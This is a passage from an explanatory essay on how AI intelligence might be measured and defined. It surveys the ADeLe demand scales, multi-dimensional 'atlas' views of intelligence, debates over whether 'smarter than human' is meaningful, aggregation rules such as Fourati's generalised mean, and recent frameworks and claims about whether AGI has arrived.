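Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to build such scales for language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their team included Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and Lucy Cheke, who also worked on the atlas paper. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

Eighteen rubrics rate what a question demands, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more of any ability. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has secretly moved might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate measure records how hard it is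 to guess the answer, since multiple choice makes many questions easier.

The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

Fifteen language models then answered the questions. For each scale, the researchers plotted a model's success against the level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, with an average accuracy of 62 per cent on the questions used. If testers added many copies of the hardest questions, its accuracy would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be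 4.3. Testing a sixteenth model would not change Llama's ability either.

The resulting cognitive profiles help to explain why language models seem to reason well on some benchmarks and poorly on others. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3 per cent on the hard version of OlymMATH, which consists of olympiad problems. Zhou and colleagues put its quantitative reasoning at level 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands only level 2, while the hard olympiad problems demand about level 4 or 5 on several scales. GPQA, a science benchmark, demands less reasoning than the easier olympiad problems but more scientific knowledge, which is why the model did slightly worse on it.

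Across the fifteen models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics, and apparently at modelling other minds. Only about 300 questions tested that ability, however.

A stricter check is whether the ratings predict which new questions a model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each model using only the demand levels. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 84 per cent of the time. This fell to 81 per cent for new kinds of task and 75 per cent for entirely new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but reached only 79 per cent on new ones. The demand ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over between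 tasks. These results are weaker evidence of measurement invariance, because a predictor fitted to one model doesn't show that a scale measures the same trait in another.

Some of the scales still use humans as a reference. The rating for length depends on how long a competent person would take, and everyday knowledge means what most people in a society know. The battery also has too few very hard questions. OpenAI's o1, the best of the fifteen models, answered 84 per cent correctly, and some models' estimated abilities were above 5, although few questions were rated that high. The scales have no upper limit, so researchers can add harder questions without changing what the existing levels mean.

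Other researchers have started to reuse the rubrics. *Scales++* (2025) applies 16 of them to choose smaller sets of benchmark questions, which makes testing cheaper. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence started the *ADeLe v1.0* platform with researchers at Microsoft and Princeton, and it offers the battery to a wider community. So far, the rubrics cover only text tasks. Comparing a language model with a crow would require new rubrics for nonverbal tasks and a set of such tasks that both could do.

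## What a many-dimensional view means for defining AGI and superintelligence

"Mapping Intelligence" doesn't define AGI, so anything its proposed atlas implies for a definition is an inference. The plainest inference is that a cognitive profile doesn't settle whether a system is an AGI. Two people could agree on every score the system got and still disagree, because one would accept a weakness that the other thought disqualifying.

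In September 2019, about a year after the atlas paper was published, four members of the *Kinds of intelligence* programme wrote about AGI. Three of them (Henry Shevlin, Matthew Crosby and Marta Halina) had co-written the atlas paper. *The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) defined AGI as AI that can solve almost all the tasks that humans can solve, but it also described general intelligence as flexibility, the ability to use the same core set of cognitive resources on many different tasks. Shevlin and his colleagues thought crows and bees were well ahead of the AI of the time in flexibility. But a crow can't do most human tasks, so a machine as flexible as a crow might count as an AGI if the test is flexibility, but not if the test is solving almost all human tasks.

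They thought no one had come close to AGI yet. To track progress, they suggested "intelligence profiles" that begin with the kinds of learning a system can do. Many organisms learn by association. Fewer, including bees, lizards and dogs, learn by watching their own species, and perhaps only humans and birds use causal reasoning to work out a task. For software without a body, they proposed measuring how well it transfers information between tasks, retains it and corrects its own errors. They judged that no AI came close to animals on any of these measures, and that it was too early to tell whether bigger networks and more computing power would be enough. They wrote this three years before ChatGPT and didn't specify which profile would be good enough for AGI.

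### Whether anything can be smarter than a human

Kevin Kelly had already drawn a much stronger conclusion from the many-dimensional picture. The central argument of Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) has two premises:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions.
2. One mind can be smarter than another only if intelligence has a single dimension.

It follows that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. To support the first premise, Kelly challenged readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel, an octopus and a few other animals by intelligence. He knew of no evidence for such a ranking, and a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no human could do. The atlas is based on much the same view of intelligence, so the argument depends on the second premise.

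That premise is false, as the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Felten admitted that every major-league center fielder was better at it than he was. They beat him at every one of those skills, so he could make the comparison without deciding how much each skill matters.

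An invented example with three dimensions shows where this reasoning works and where it stops:

| | Reasoning | Memory | Social skill | Average with equal weights | Average with 60% on social skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Machine A | 60 | 70 | 55 | 61.7 | 59 |
| Machine B | 90 | 90 | 20 | 66.7 | 48 |

Machine A is ahead of the human on every dimension, so it wins under any weights. The three scales don't need a common unit, because only who is ahead on each one matters. Machine B is ahead on only two. It beats the human if the dimensions count equally, but loses if social skill counts for 60 per cent and the other two for 20 per cent each. Kelly's conclusion is wrong about machine A but roughly right about machine B, because calling B "smarter" means little until somebody chooses the weights.

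Felten's reply needs an agreed list of dimensions. A commenter on his post objected that people know the component skills of center field much better than those of intelligence. If the list above also included smell, and the human had the better sense of smell, machine A would no longer beat the human on every dimension. Dividing intelligence more finely makes such exceptions easier to find.

Kelly also had an argument that doesn't depend on the meaning of "smarter". Engineers always face trade-offs, he wrote, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist, and no single AI will do everything better than people. He compared this with physical machines, none of which beats an average person at every physical task. His prediction about what people can build may be right, but the trade-off doesn't establish it. As Felten noted, a superintelligence only has to outperform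 humans, and a general AI could lose to a specialised chess program and still beat every human player.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which many later writers have adopted, already allows for many dimensions. It requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so applying it doesn't require a total score. Disputes about how to weight the domains remain, however, because somebody still has to decide which domains are of interest and how many exceptions "virtually all" permits.

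### The case for dropping the categories

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful case against ranking minds on a single scale. They argue that "human-level" is a shifting standard, since people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once computers had mastered it. The standard also favours whatever humans happen to be good at. Nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence because they can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

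Chilson and Schwitzgebel object mainly to combining abilities into a single total. Someone could list every type of task, weight them all and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but another set of weights would be about as plausible and give a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no fact that could decide between the two, because they doubt that general intelligence is one unified thing. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it covers more kinds of goal and environment. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also treat generality as a matter of degree, but they measure it with a single number for a given set of tasks, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think anyone could choose a neutral set.

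Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with errors that few humans would make. Their main example is image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes that no person would notice. Experiments later found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, although critics had taken the mistakes as proof that the classifiers understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence against human intelligence. In their view, neither a bizarre failure nor a high IQ score is enough to show whether an AI has general intelligence.

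Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose dropping the whole scheme of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv also proposed abandoning the concept of AGI in February 2026, according to *Intelligence Is Not General. It Never Was*. Dropping the whole scheme goes further than the argument about weights can support. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric. Some comparisons evidently hold under nearly every choice of weights, even if no choice is correct, and the old categories could still be useful for those.

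The warning about forecasts in "Mapping Intelligence" is more persuasive. Following the philosopher Susan Schneider, the paper argues that an AI could become superhuman in many respects without ever having a humanlike profile, so people who wait for a humanlike AI as a sign of what is coming may be caught off guard. Felten likewise expected machines to overtake people gradually, on one dimension after another. For safety, one dimension can matter more than the total, since an AI that could engineer a pandemic virus would be dangerous even if it had poor social skills.

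### Turning a profile into a verdict

Anyone who wants to define AGI by a cognitive profile needs a rule for turning the scores into a verdict, and the choice of rule matters most when the scores are uneven. Suppose that researchers tested a system on ten faculties and found it at the 99th percentile of people on nine of them and at the 20th on the last. There are several ways to reduce this to one number:

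| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 91.1 |
| Geometric mean | 84.4 |
| Harmonic mean | 71.0 |
| Minimum | 20 |

This system is an AGI if the definition requires an average of 90, but not if it requires at least the human median on every faculty. Both definitions use the same measurements and differ only in how far a strength can make up for a weakness.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts all four rules into one formula. For *n* scores from *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalised mean is:

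*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

This is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* falls towards minus infinity. The lower *p* is, the more a weak score pulls down the result. Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which avoids choosing a single value but still requires choosing the range.

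### Definitions that set a standard

Fourati tried his measure on scores from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human mental abilities, and gave each a weight of 10 per cent:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
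|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's profile is very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Fourati's measure cuts GPT-5's total from 58 per cent, by his figures, to 24 per cent, and GPT-4's to 7 per cent. Most of the fall comes from the zero for memory storage. Raising that score from 0 to 30 per cent of its maximum would lift GPT-5's arithmetic mean from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean from 0 to about 54.

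The measure is partly meant to be this sensitive, but this also makes its results fragile. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent instead of 0. A number a thousand times smaller would have halved that mean. He also notes that GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark, are closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak support, because percentages on two different tests can be close by chance.

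The choice of mean matters less for defining AGI than for measuring progress towards it. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system an AGI only at 100 per cent, and no domain can contribute more than its 10 per cent, so superhuman mathematics can't make up for a poor memory. Any of the means would give 100 only to a system with full marks in every domain. Below 100, the total can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall could have no long-term memory storage, a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

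Many educated adults would presumably also fall short of full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 per cent represents somebody who has mastered everything tested, which is more than having a degree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies another gap, since the definition doesn't state whether a system may wait for a person's prompt before acting.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), Google DeepMind's framework, sets no threshold for AGI. It divides cognition into perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning, and adds two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition. Memory is one faculty in this framework, with working memory placed under executive functions, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give memory three of their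 ten domains. Weighting the items in each list equally would therefore penalise a forgetful system by different amounts.

Burnell and colleagues propose to evaluate a system in three stages. Researchers first test it on many tasks for each faculty. The questions are private, so the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent party checks the results. Researchers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they plot the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty.

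The framework gives three example profiles. The first has significant weaknesses, meaning that it falls below the human median on at least one faculty. The system with nine scores at the 99th percentile and one at the 20th would fit this profile. The second profile is above the median on all ten faculties, and the third is at the 99th percentile on all ten. Burnell and colleagues offer no rule for combining the faculties, but their examples come close to classifying a system by its lowest score.

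They describe the second system as matching at least half of the human sample. It beats half of the people on each faculty, but not necessarily the same half each time. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would pass this test by scoring above the median on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share must be higher, but still well short of half.

The framework has some personal links to the atlas. Burnell's CV lists a post at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 2021 to 2023, and in their acknowledgements Burnell and colleagues thank Lucy Cheke and José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the atlas paper, for feedback. But they don't cite the atlas paper, and they had decades of psychology to draw on, so these links aren't evidence that one project grew out of the other.

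Bhatnagar and colleagues wanted to stop treating humans as the fixed reference point for intelligence, whereas Burnell and colleagues measure everything against a human sample. That makes sense for deciding whether an AI has reached human level. It works less well for superintelligence, because a system that beats everybody outperforms 100 per cent of the sample whether its margin is narrow or huge. Percentiles also can't measure abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give the example of sensing with lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and expect to revise their list as AI develops more such abilities.

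### The argument that AGI is already here

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued, without using a scoring system, that language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, the four require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. They don't require perfection or mastery of every task, because no individual human has either.

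They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation at the level of a Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They consider the first two tiers met and think the third is too much to demand, since few humans reach it.

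This approach is much more forgiving of weakness in one dimension. Chen and his co-authors accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and ask whether people would excuse the same failing in a human. Long-term memory shows the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues treat GPT-5's inability to store new memories as a major barrier to AGI. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, compared language models to patients with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and argued that people with such deficits can still be generally intelligent. Both positions are reasonable. Hendrycks and colleagues describe what a healthy adult can do, while Duffy describes how much a person can lose before others stop calling them intelligent.

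Other philosophers in the same discussion found gaps in the argument. Daniel Story noticed that the commentary begins by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do, but later dismisses the need for a body as human-centred bias. If human tasks set the standard, leaving out those that involve movement requires a further argument. Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour, because an enormous table of stored answers could pass a Turing test without being intelligent. His objection applies equally to the atlas and to the other two definitions, which also rely on what systems do. It matters more for deciding whether an AI really thinks than for finding out which tasks it can do.

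*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the commentary, offers a view closer to the atlas's. If general intelligence is a set of intertwined abilities, then current AI has it in one sense but not in another.

People still announce whether AGI has arrived without saying what they mean by it. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts that Gary Marcus objected within hours that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but that definition couldn't settle the dispute without new tests, since its project page has scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.
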